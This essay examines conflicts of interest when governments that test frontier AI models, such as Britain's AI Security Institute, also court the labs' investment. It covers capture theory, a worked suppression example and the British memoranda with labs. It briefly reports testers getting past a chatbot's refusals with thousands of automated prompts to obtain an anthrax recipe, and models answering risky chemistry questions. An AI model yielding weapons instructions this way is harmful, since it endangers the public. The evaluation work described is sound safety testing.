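# Conflicts of interest when a government both tests frontier AI labs and courts their investment

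## Who tests frontier AI for governments, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Several governments run institutes that test the most capable AI models for danger. The same governments want the companies behind those models to build data centres in their countries and supply software to their public services, and some have signed agreements to that effect. This looks like a conflict of interest, but whether it is one depends on what the institutes do and on how one defines the term, which people tend to use loosely.

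Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general AI models. There are few of them, and most are American (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to a US company). Until 2023 only the labs could test their unreleased models for danger, and, as TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) pointed out, they had a commercial reason to press on whatever the tests found. So state evaluators, the government bodies that test frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, began as a remedy for a conflict of interest. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British one as prime minister, still defends it on the grounds that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

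### The British and American institutes

Sunak's government announced a taskforce on the most advanced models in April 2023. A month later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street. According to TIME, the meeting opened with a polite discussion of what AI could do for the British economy. Sunak then turned to the risks and got all three to agree that officials could test new models before release.

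In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) trace these steps in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* and say that the British process heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes that followed. In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials. Mark Say reports in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that, according to the government, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and the institute would gain a team on criminal misuse. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* covered both the change and a new government partnership with Anthropic. AISI belonged to the science and technology ministry until July 2026, when the government announced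 that it would break up that ministry and move the institute to the Cabinet Office.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 100 staff. They try to find out whether a model can help someone attack a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon, whether it could escape its operators' control, and how much work it takes to get past its safeguards. In May 2026 The New York Times described four testers trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. AISI passes such results to the lab, which tries to fix the problem. AISI also counts informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments among its main tasks.

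The American evaluator has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He called it "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The news site FedScoop judged at the time that its main role had stayed more or less the same. By late October 2026 the department had renamed it again, and its page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name probably stems from President Trump's 29 September order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

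CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for demonstrable dangers, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign models for back doors. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that CAISSI wrote with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations. The answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered most of the time, even when they had recognised a question as potentially risky.

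NIST also expects CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international standards. These duties give CAISI a dual mandate, meaning it must both promote an industry and oversee it. AISI does not list promoting the industry among its tasks.

An executive order of June 2026 gave the United States a second route for testing, limited to cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides, by a classified standard, which models count as especially capable. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This route is also voluntary, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly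 disclaims any power to require a licence or clearance for a model.

These bodies test and advise, but none of them can license a model or fine a lab. Araujo and colleagues treat this lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the first institutes. The European Union's AI Office differs because it does regulate. Lutnick said of AI in May 2025, "We're not going to regulate it," in remarks about the American institute that ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reprints.

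A drug regulator with a conflict of interest might approve a bad drug under pressure. AISI does not approve or reject AI models, so pressure could only affect its findings and advice: what it tests, how it words the results, and who gets to read them.

### Primary and secondary interests

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a 1993 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on a professional's judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is what a professional acting on other people's behalf is meant to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. Money is the obvious secondary interest, but Thompson also counts prestige and the wish to help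 family and friends.

Thompson did not think secondary interests were bad, since doctors have to earn a living and researchers need grants. The problem arises when such an interest influences a judgement that it shouldn't. The definition doesn't require wrongdoing, so a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even if every prescription is scrupulous. This is a practical choice, because outsiders can see that the doctor owns shares but can rarely see the motives behind a prescription.

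AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had a textbook conflict of interest because he was an early backer of Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. He sold his stake after he joined, which removed the secondary interest behind the conflict. The sale was an expensive decision, since the New York Times puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and says it could soon reach $900 billion.

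That was an individual conflict. An institutional conflict arises from an organisation's own aims or finances, even if no individual in it stands to gain. A university that owns the patent on a drug has one when its hospital runs the trial, however honest the doctors are. A government that tests AI labs while seeking their investment also has one, because it would want the data centre even if none of the officials involved owned shares.

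As TIME described in January 2025, British ministers have a reason not to antagonise the heads of the labs too much, because those few people can expand or withdraw a local industry that the government is counting on for growth. For a while, one ministry held both interests. It oversaw AISI's creation and also launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for getting economic benefit out of AI, according to the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here*. Hogarth's remedy would not work here, because a government cannot sell its interest in economic growth.

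### A data centre and a test report

In a hypothetical case, a government is trying to persuade a lab to build a large data centre in a region that badly needs the jobs. The government's own institute has just tested the lab's new model and got past its safeguards in an afternoon. The institute's report is due a week before the government and the lab sign the contract.

The primary interest is the public's interest in a true answer about how dangerous the model is, and the secondary interest is the data centre. The minister who answers for the institute and also wants the contract signed holds both interests, and so has the conflict. If one minister oversees the institute and another negotiates the deal, the conflict moves up to whoever is in charge of both, usually the prime minister. The testers may have no stake in the contract and may not know about it. The lab would certainly like a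 mild report, but nobody has asked it to judge its model on the public's behalf.

Someone might object that jobs are a public interest too, so a minister who weighs them against another public good is doing their job and shouldn't be said to have a conflict of interest. I think this objection is half right.

A minister can properly consider jobs when deciding whether the country still wants an AI company given the danger its model poses, because that is a question of policy. How much danger the model poses is a question of fact, and jobs don't affect whether it can give an accurate recipe for anthrax. The conflict of interest exists because the same person can answer both questions. In practice the two are harder to separate, since decisions about what to test first or how much to publish are also partly policy.

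### Bias and capture

The minister in this case has a conflict of interest even if the report is published exactly as the testers wrote it. The report is biased only if that interest changes the judgement, for example if the minister's office asks for a softer summary and gets one for the sake of the contract.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell why a report contains little detail. According to TIME, AISI often keeps its results private, citing security and intellectual property. A nervous minister could have had details removed, or a tester could have sensibly left them out to avoid publishing a method for breaking the safeguards.

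Regulatory capture is a still bigger claim. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserve the term for regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers away from the public interest and towards its own. One softened report would not be enough. Even a long run of them might not qualify, because the minister in the invented case may have softened them to secure the jobs, without the lab asking. The public would be just as badly informed, but investigators looking for lobbying would find none.

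Real evidence tends to be more ambiguous than either story. Lawyers at Pillsbury wrote that the White House had reportedly edited the June 2026 order on frontier models to meet industry concerns. This is industry influence on policy, and it could be part of a pattern. But governments often consult the companies their policies affect, sometimes for good reasons, and we can't infer from the edit whether any test result has changed. People who say "capture" when they mean "conflict" have to prove much more than their point requires.

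### Independent of whom?

People usually respond to a conflict of interest by asking for an independent evaluator, but "independent" has at least three meanings here. An evaluator is independent of the lab if it does not rely on the lab for money, favours or future jobs. It is independent of ministers if no politician can delay or rewrite its findings, and of other governments if no foreign state can decide what it sees or publishes.

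An evaluator can be independent of the labs but not of the government, or the other way round. A private testing firm hired by a lab may be free from ministers' influence, but the lab pays it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes something close to the reverse for the American cyber tests: "independent assessment" by federally funded research centres, such as the one that MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs for national security work. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, so they have no stake in how a model scores. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, so using them would do little to address a worry that the government itself wanted a particular answer.

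AISI's position is mixed on all three counts. It is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on fees from the labs, but it needs their goodwill because they give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. It is part of the government, and in May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister on AI. This probably helps its findings reach the top of government, but also puts it close to the people who want the labs' investment.

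Independence from other governments gets less attention, and for Britain it may be the hardest kind to secure. Most of the labs are American, and the British government has minimal jurisdiction over them. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, The New York Times reported. This suggests that AISI has good standing with Anthropic, but it is unclear what would happen if the American government objected to such access. TIME suggested in January 2025 that the American institute might be better placed to secure sole access. The two institutes have also tested models jointly, according to NIST. The American institute is AISI's closest partner in this work, and its duties now include defending American technology against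 foreign regulation.

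## How an interest in investment could change a safety test

Officials make many small decisions between the day a state evaluator picks a model to test and the day a minister reads the result, and a wish for investment could affect any of them. In the hypothetical data-centre case, the pressure came only after the testing was done. It could have come much earlier, which might have prevented the awkward result.

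### From choosing a model to briefing a minister

No institute can test every model for every danger. Officials who wanted to protect the contract could move the lab's new model down the queue, or ask the testers to look at chemical weapons this year and leave cyber attacks for the next. Governments also choose which dangers a whole institute tests for. In 2025 the American government narrowed its institute's focus to demonstrable risks, as Mehta notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). There are decent reasons for that focus unrelated to investment, but testers are unlikely to find a danger they aren't looking for. Outsiders can read the list of dangers, but probably can't see the order in which models are tested. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes explain how they decide what to examine first, which would at least let people notice when a choice departed from the criteria.

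The depth of testing matters as much as its coverage. AISI testers got an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot that had refused their direct requests. If they had stopped at those requests, they could have truthfully reported that it refused. Depth also depends on what the lab lets testers see. Mehta proposes counting an hour of testing in full only if the tester can examine the model's internals, and as a fifth of an hour if the tester can only send prompts. With these placeholder weights, 500 hours of prompting count as 100 hours with full access. The institute's logs would record how long the testers spent and what access they had, but outsiders would know only if the institute told them.

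After the test, someone has to summarize pages of transcripts in a few sentences. Suppose the testers write that they got past the safeguards in an afternoon, and the minister's office suggests "expert testers identified areas where safeguards could be strengthened". Both statements are true, but only the first would worry a reader. The drafts leave a record of this step, but people outside government will normally need a leak or an inquiry to see them.

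A government could delay a test report until after an investment deal is signed, without changing anything the testers wrote. Such a delay is easy to defend, since the lab may need time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, and outsiders will notice the delay only if the institute had announced a publication date. If the institute publishes nothing, outsiders may not even know that a test took place.

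The minister still has to decide what to do with the findings. Mehta points out that discovering a risk is different from acting on it, and because these evaluators can't block a release, an accurate report can lead to no action. Inaction may be a legitimate policy decision. If the findings are public, voters can at least see that the minister was warned.

The earlier pressure comes, the less evidence it seems to leave. A cancelled test produces no result to compare anything with, while a paragraph cut from a report can still be found in an earlier draft.

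### What an industry can get from a state

Economists have several theories of why officials might give in to such pressure, or even anticipate it. These theories mostly describe regulators and employees, so they only partly apply to an evaluator.

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Unlike a company, the state can coerce people, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back competing products or fix prices. In return, the industry gives political parties the votes and resources they need. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses so little that finding out about it isn't worth the trouble.

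Some of Stigler's evidence comes from state weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. Across the American states, Stigler found that limits tended to be lower where trucks threatened the railways more, and higher where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good.

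AISI has no regulatory powers, so it can offer a lab little of what industries wanted from government in Stigler's account. It can't keep rivals out of the market or set prices. The most it can offer directly is a good result, which a lab might show to customers or to legislators considering regulation. But other parts of the same government have things a lab wants. Stigler mentions that airlines supported subsidies for airports, and a lab that needs cheap electricity for a data centre is in much the same position. Stigler's industries approached politicians, whereas a government that courts investment approaches the lab, so the lab may not need to ask for anything.

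The theory is doubtful even for regulators. A writer in the online magazine ProMarket thinks Stigler overstated his case when he said that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related objection that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against their competitors in recent decades.

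### An agency that says it found nothing

An evaluator does have information, which is the subject of a second theory. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a working paper that became a journal article in 1991, models a monopoly, an agency that monitors it and a Congress that decides what to pay it. The firm knows whether its costs are naturally high or low. Congress doesn't, so it has to offer enough to keep a high-cost firm going, and a low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one and keep the difference. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs. It can't forge proof, so it can lie only by claiming that it found nothing.

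A low-cost firm would pay the agency for that lie. Congress can prevent the deal by giving the agency a large enough bonus for producing the proof. Suppose the firm gains G from the agency's silence, and each £1 of benefit to the agency costs the firm £(1 + λ), where λ covers things like the risk of getting caught and the inefficiency of paying in favours. The bonus must then be at least G/(1 + λ). If silence is worth £10 million to the firm, and the firm must spend £2 for each £1 that reaches the agency, the bonus must be at least £5 million. Because bonuses are expensive, Congress also reduces G by offering high-cost firms a contract with weaker incentives to cut costs. This leaves a low-cost firm less to gain by posing as a high-cost firm, but Congress has to accept some inefficiency.

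A firm can reward an agency without bribing it. Laffont and Tirole's list of rewards includes future jobs (a route that studies of staff who move between agencies and firms try to measure), friendships, and a firm's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. It also includes help for politicians who have influence over the agency, such as the votes of people who live near the firm's plants. A data centre in a region short of jobs would easily fit this list.

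Much of this applies to AI testing. Testers know things about a model that ministers and voters don't. A transcript of a chatbot explaining how to make anthrax is close to the kind of proof Laffont and Tirole describe, because it is hard to dispute but easy to leave out of a report. There is no price to regulate, but a lab still gains from testers staying silent about a bad result if it would put off customers.

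The model is a weaker fit for the politicians in charge. It assumes a Congress that wants only what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole themselves call an oversimplification. In the data-centre case, the minister wants the contract and is unlikely to offer the institute a bonus for reporting bad news. Laffont and Tirole suggest treating the agency and the politicians who oversee it as one party, and the rest of the legislature as the party that depends on them for information. That version is probably more realistic for a government that both tests labs and courts their investment.

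They also add a rival interest group, residents who want less pollution, and find that the residents gain from silence too, because an ill-informed Congress orders less production. The two groups' pressures therefore add up instead of cancelling out. This is worrying because something similar could happen to a test report. The lab might want it kept quiet to protect sales, the minister to protect the contract, and security officials for the good reason that it describes how to carry out an attack.

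### The task that nobody can measure

Laffont and Tirole take the agency's chance of discovering the truth as given. But officials can also fail to discover it without any deal or dishonesty, because other work rewards them more. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study employees with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expect to make teachers drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and writing.

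In the main version of the model, the burden of work on an employee depends only on their total effort across all tasks, so a bigger reward for one task leads them to put less effort into the others. If nobody can measure a task, a bonus can't restore the effort lost from it, and the best contract may be a fixed wage.

A department that both tests AI models and courts investment from the labs would probably come to favour the investment, even if everyone in it cared about safety, because the benefits of investment are easier to measure. A minister can announce the sum, the number of jobs and the date when building starts, but nobody can count the attacks prevented by another month of testing.

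This applies more to a minister or a department than to the testers, who presumably earn the same salary whatever they find. It also applies more to the American institute, with its dual mandate, than to AISI. But even an institute that only does testing has a version of the problem, because it can measure how many models it has tested and how quickly more easily than how thoroughly.

Besides fixed pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. For a government, this would mean one minister for investment and another for testing, although the prime minister would still answer for both.

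### What would prove capture

These theories explain how a test could go wrong, which is different from showing that one has. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who write about regulation often confuse the two. They give the example of a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the murder. Detectives should investigate the son, but the argument alone is hardly enough to convict him.

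Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of capture. The person making the claim must say what the public interest is, in a form that critics could show to be wrong. They must show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. And they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss insist on intent because firms often benefit from officials' mistakes, from coincidence, or from rules that also serve the public. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but think that mistaken claims of capture are currently far more common.

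The standard is hard to meet. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the railway regulator, because the regulator would come to share the railroads' view. The letter shows only what a man with a stake in the matter predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss think American airline regulation comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they have doubts about the evidence of the industry's intent.

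For the data-centre report, an investigator would need the testers' draft, the published version, messages in which the lab pressed for the change, and an account of what the public should have learned. Carpenter has suggested, also in ProMarket, that statutes can define the public interest. Ministers set up AISI by announcement rather than by statute, so an investigator might have to rely on its stated task of informing policymakers.

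The research on capture in AI policy falls well short of this. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts mostly worried that AI companies would end up with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. In 15 of the interviews, they named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, as a channel of influence. They named advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, information management in nine, and influence through the media and through social status in seven each.

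Agenda-setting is the channel closest to choosing which dangers to test for, and pressure on that choice would leave the least evidence. But the interviews covered policy in general and took place before the American institute took on its present duties. The numbers reflect what a small group of experts believed and don't show that a company changed any particular decision.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, often alongside the argument that regulation stifles innovation. They state that they did not try to determine how much capture occurs or what causes it. In *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022), Yackee uses 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that people who lose a policy fight are quicker to call the process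 captured.

There are still general reasons to expect trouble. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid change, the concentration of resources in a few firms, and the knowledge gap between the industry and its regulators. State evaluators help narrow this gap by giving governments their own experts. How much this helps depends on whether other people can believe what those experts publish.

### How much a clean report is worth

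A hypothetical example shows how suppression would affect that belief. Suppose that 20% of new models have a serious flaw, and that testers detect 90% of these flaws and never report a flaw that isn't there. When they detect one, there is a probability q that someone suppresses the finding and the institute issues a clean report.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 have a flaw. The testers detect 180 of these and miss 20. If q is zero, the institute issues 820 clean reports (for the 800 sound models and the 20 misses), so the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 20 in 820, or about 2.4%. If q is 0.3, another 54 flawed models get clean reports, and the chance rises to 74 in 874, or 8.5%. At q = 0.5 it is 110 in 910, or 12.1%. The general formula is:

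P(flaw | clean report) = (0.02 + 0.18q) / (0.82 + 0.18q)

If q is 1, this gives 20%, the same as before the test. Shallow testing does the same damage as suppression. If nobody suppresses anything but the testers stop early and detect only 63% of flaws, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is again 8.5%, and there is no hidden finding to leak.

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. Capture of an evaluator that suppresses half of what it finds could be either. A clean report still lowers the estimated chance of a flaw from 20% to 12.1% for a reader who knows about the suppression and allows for it. But a minister who demands extra safeguards whenever the chance of a flaw is above 5% would demand them if there were no evaluator. Given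 a clean report and unaware of the suppression, the same minister would put the chance at 2.4% and let the model through without them, when the chance is really 12.1%.

Now suppose the institute has never suppressed anything, but outsiders can't tell. They think it equally likely that it suppresses nothing and that it suppresses 60% of what it detects. Their average estimate of q is 0.3, and if their doubts are unrelated to this particular model, only the average matters in the formula. They should therefore put the chance of a flaw at 8.5%, even though the testers did nothing wrong. For anyone who shares the minister's 5% threshold, a clean report stops being reassuring once their average estimate of suppression reaches about 12%.

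Reports of flaws don't lose value this way, because in the example the testers never raise false alarms. An institute could therefore build trust by publishing bad news, but it would take a long time. A scrupulous institute would report flaws in 18% of its tests, and one that suppressed half of the flaws it found would report them in 9%. Over 20 tests, the first would report flaws roughly four times and the second roughly twice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outsiders would also need to know how many of the models had flaws to begin with.

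## The investment, computing and public-service deals

Outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone has softened a test report, but they can read many of the agreements that might give an official a reason to soften one. In 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AISI at the time, signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An MoU states what two parties intend to do together, and none of these three is legally binding. Each covers both AISI's work with the lab and the business the government hopes to do with it.

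### The three British memoranda

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the earliest of these deals on 13 February 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. They would also use data from Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models, and draw on the company's systems to support British start-ups and universities. Another aim was "securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure", a broad phrase that could cover data centres and much else.

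The government's offer in return is harder to identify. The text mentions British strengths in research and data, but no money, land or contract. Anthropic mostly got the chance to show its products to a very large potential customer. AISI would continue its existing research with Anthropic, so that the two could understand and reduce the risks of AI "to enable the significant AI opportunities". A technology ministry can reasonably want that, but the wording makes the safety work sound like a step towards the economic work.

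After this memorandum, DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic says the project builds on the memorandum.

The OpenAI agreement followed on 21 July 2025. Kyle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it, although the published text lists no signatories. After some general remarks about the promise of AI, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has three short sections:

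- **Adoption.** OpenAI and DSIT would look for uses of AI across government and business, possibly including justice, defence and education.
- **Infrastructure.** OpenAI would help DSIT find ways to deliver the government's building plans. This might include taking part in AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government helps developers build data centres.
- **Technical information.** The two might expand OpenAI's partnership with AISI to include a new programme for sharing information about what its models can do and how dangerous they are.

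One document of about two pages covers a possible data centre, possible sales to the government and possible information for the people who test the product. Nearly every specific item follows the words "may include", so OpenAI could keep to the memorandum while doing very little of it. The closing disclaimer says "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", a sentence that also appears in the Anthropic text. This presumably means that signing neither helps nor hurts a company that later bids for government work, but read literally, it might rule out only hurting the company's chances.

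The three subjects may share a document only for convenience, since a single department handled all of them and no clause makes one depend on another. The combination could help the testers, because a lab that wants government business has a reason to be generous with AISI. It could also hinder them, because if OpenAI shared less than AISI had hoped, DSIT would have to complain to a company that it was also asking to build data centres. It isn't clear from the text which effect is stronger, and neither side has to do anything if the other disappoints it.

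The Google DeepMind agreement of December 2025 is longer and more carefully drafted. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, signed it with Demis Hassabis, the lab's chief executive. Google LLC of Mountain View, California, is the formal party for the company, and the agreement runs for 36 months.

According to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), Google DeepMind will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and try to develop a version of Gemini, its main family of models, based on England's national curriculum. British scientists get priority access to the company's research tools, including AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. The government will help with the practical problems of setting up automated laboratories and work with the company to decide which scientific datasets to prepare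 for AI.

AISI gets more from this agreement than from the other two. Google DeepMind will give it "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange information with it on security risks, economic effects and signs that AI progress is speeding up. The agreement does not qualify the commitment to priority access with a "may", but that commitment is no more binding than the rest. AISI also signed a separate research agreement with the lab, which AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes as an important part of DSIT's broader partnership.

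This memorandum is also the only one of the three to mention a conflict of interest. It says that neither party intends to do anything that "could give rise to an organisational conflict of interest" in relation to future procurement, and that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in any competition. This is a clear improvement on the earlier disclaimer, but it deals only with fairness to rival bidders. If a department wanted to buy Gemini for its staff just as AISI found a serious flaw in the underlying model, the government could have an interest in a mild report even if the competition for the contract was fair. The memorandum has no clause about that.

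The agreement does not cover data centres, but DSIT promoted it alongside investment figures. In its press release, DSIT (2025) said that a wider technology pact with the United States had helped to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone, or over £816 million a day, though this money was "committed" and not necessarily spent.

### Growth zones and a state venture fund

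The things a lab would most want from a government, such as quick access to electricity, come from other programmes. In an AI Growth Zone, developers get faster planning decisions, help connecting to the grid, support with energy prices and a single office to deal with. Local councils keep the business rates, a tax on commercial property, over the long term. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, set out the strategy in a November 2025 statement, UK Parliament's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), which made it a critical goal for Britain to be "an AI maker, rather than an AI taker".

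The expected sums are large but appear inconsistent. A parliamentary question republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the forecast for the North East zone at £30 billion of private investment and over 5,000 jobs. UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026) announced another zone in January, and by April there were five. Narayan said that together they had "the potential to deliver £28 billion", less than the earlier forecast for the North East alone. The two figures may count different things, but it is hard to hold anyone to a total that can change this much.

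The government also invests directly through its Sovereign AI unit, which runs a £500 million fund, launched in April 2026, that buys shares in young British AI companies. DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* gives the typical investment as £1–10 million but omits individual amounts as commercially sensitive. Companies can also get up to a million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, according to Sovereign AI. That equals roughly 114 chips running for a year, which is useful to a start-up but trivial for a frontier lab. The fund's pitch to founders lists AISI among Britain's strengths, so the institute's reputation is already helping to attract business.

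AISI would not test most of the fund's companies, but two of the five listed in Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* matter here. Ineffable Intelligence, led by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, is building algorithms that discover new knowledge instead of copying what people already know, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). If it succeeds, Britain will part-own a frontier lab that its institute ought to test. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Hassabis founded as an offshoot of Google DeepMind, is a weaker link, because a bad report on Gemini would probably do little to its value. Even so, the government is now buying shares in companies with close ties to the field its institute oversees, although AISI's chair sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined.

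The fund's stakes in these companies are probably small. In November 2026 it joined an investment round that raised over £500 million for the chip designer Fractile and valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If the fund put in £10 million, the top of its usual range, it would own about 0.2% of the company. A finance minister would not distort a safety report to protect a stake that small. Prestige may matter more, since ministers have publicly endorsed these companies as proof that Britain can build AI.

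The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) announced a further stake that month, in the defence firm Agon. The Cabinet Office, AISI's new home, also took over AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. It therefore keeps AI promotion and testing close together, as DSIT did.

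### What happened to Stargate UK

Stargate UK is the best test of what such agreements deliver, because it had a named lab, a place and a date. OpenAI announced it on 16 September 2025 with Nvidia, the chip company, and Nscale, which builds data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) presented it as a follow-up to the July memorandum and listed Cobalt Park, in the North East growth zone, as one of its sites. Stargate UK would run OpenAI's models in the UK for customers such as public services and banks.

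OpenAI committed only to consider renting chips. It said it "will explore offtake up to 8,000 GPUs" in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 in time. Offtake means paying to use capacity that another company builds. The North East Combined Authority, the regional government, described the plan more firmly. Its *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* says the first phase "will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs".

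On 9 April 2026, just after that quarter ended, OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) noted that the company was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* said that the regulatory complaint was mainly about copyright and that wider uncertainties may have been the real cause.

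Ministers were unconvinced by OpenAI's reasons. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), Narayan pointed out that neither energy pricing nor regulation had changed since the government announced the zone. He added that Cobalt Park was talking to other possible customers and that the programme did not depend on any single investor. Parallel Parliament also records that, when asked whether Nscale would still invest in the zone, he called such discussions commercially sensitive. A day later, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, he said that investment decisions were a matter for private companies. This is true, but it fits poorly with the government's practice of announcing those decisions as its own successes.

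By July it was unclear how serious the plan had ever been. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reported the Guardian's finding that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement. Nobody had applied for planning permission or started construction at Cobalt Park. An earlier Guardian investigation had found a scaffolding yard on the site of a planned supercomputer.

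Microsoft had agreed to lease capacity from Nscale at a planned data centre in Loughton, north-east of London, but pulled out in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). The site was to cost £2 billion, and it may not get power from the grid until the 2030s. Nscale says it remains committed, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

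QTS, a data-centre operator that is owned by the investment firm Blackstone and builds no AI models, has made the most solid progress in the North East. It has begun preparing a site at Cambois, about 11 miles from Cobalt Park. Data Centre Review's *QTS reaffirms commitment to North East AI Growth Zone* puts its plans at up to £10 billion. That would be a third of the £30 billion forecast for the zone, but Blackstone announced the project in September 2024, a year before the zone existed.

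Data centres take years to build, so unfinished projects are not necessarily failures, but OpenAI's first 8,000 chips missed their deadline. The government has not changed course. In November 2026 its growth minister said that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure", according to Chen's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (2026).

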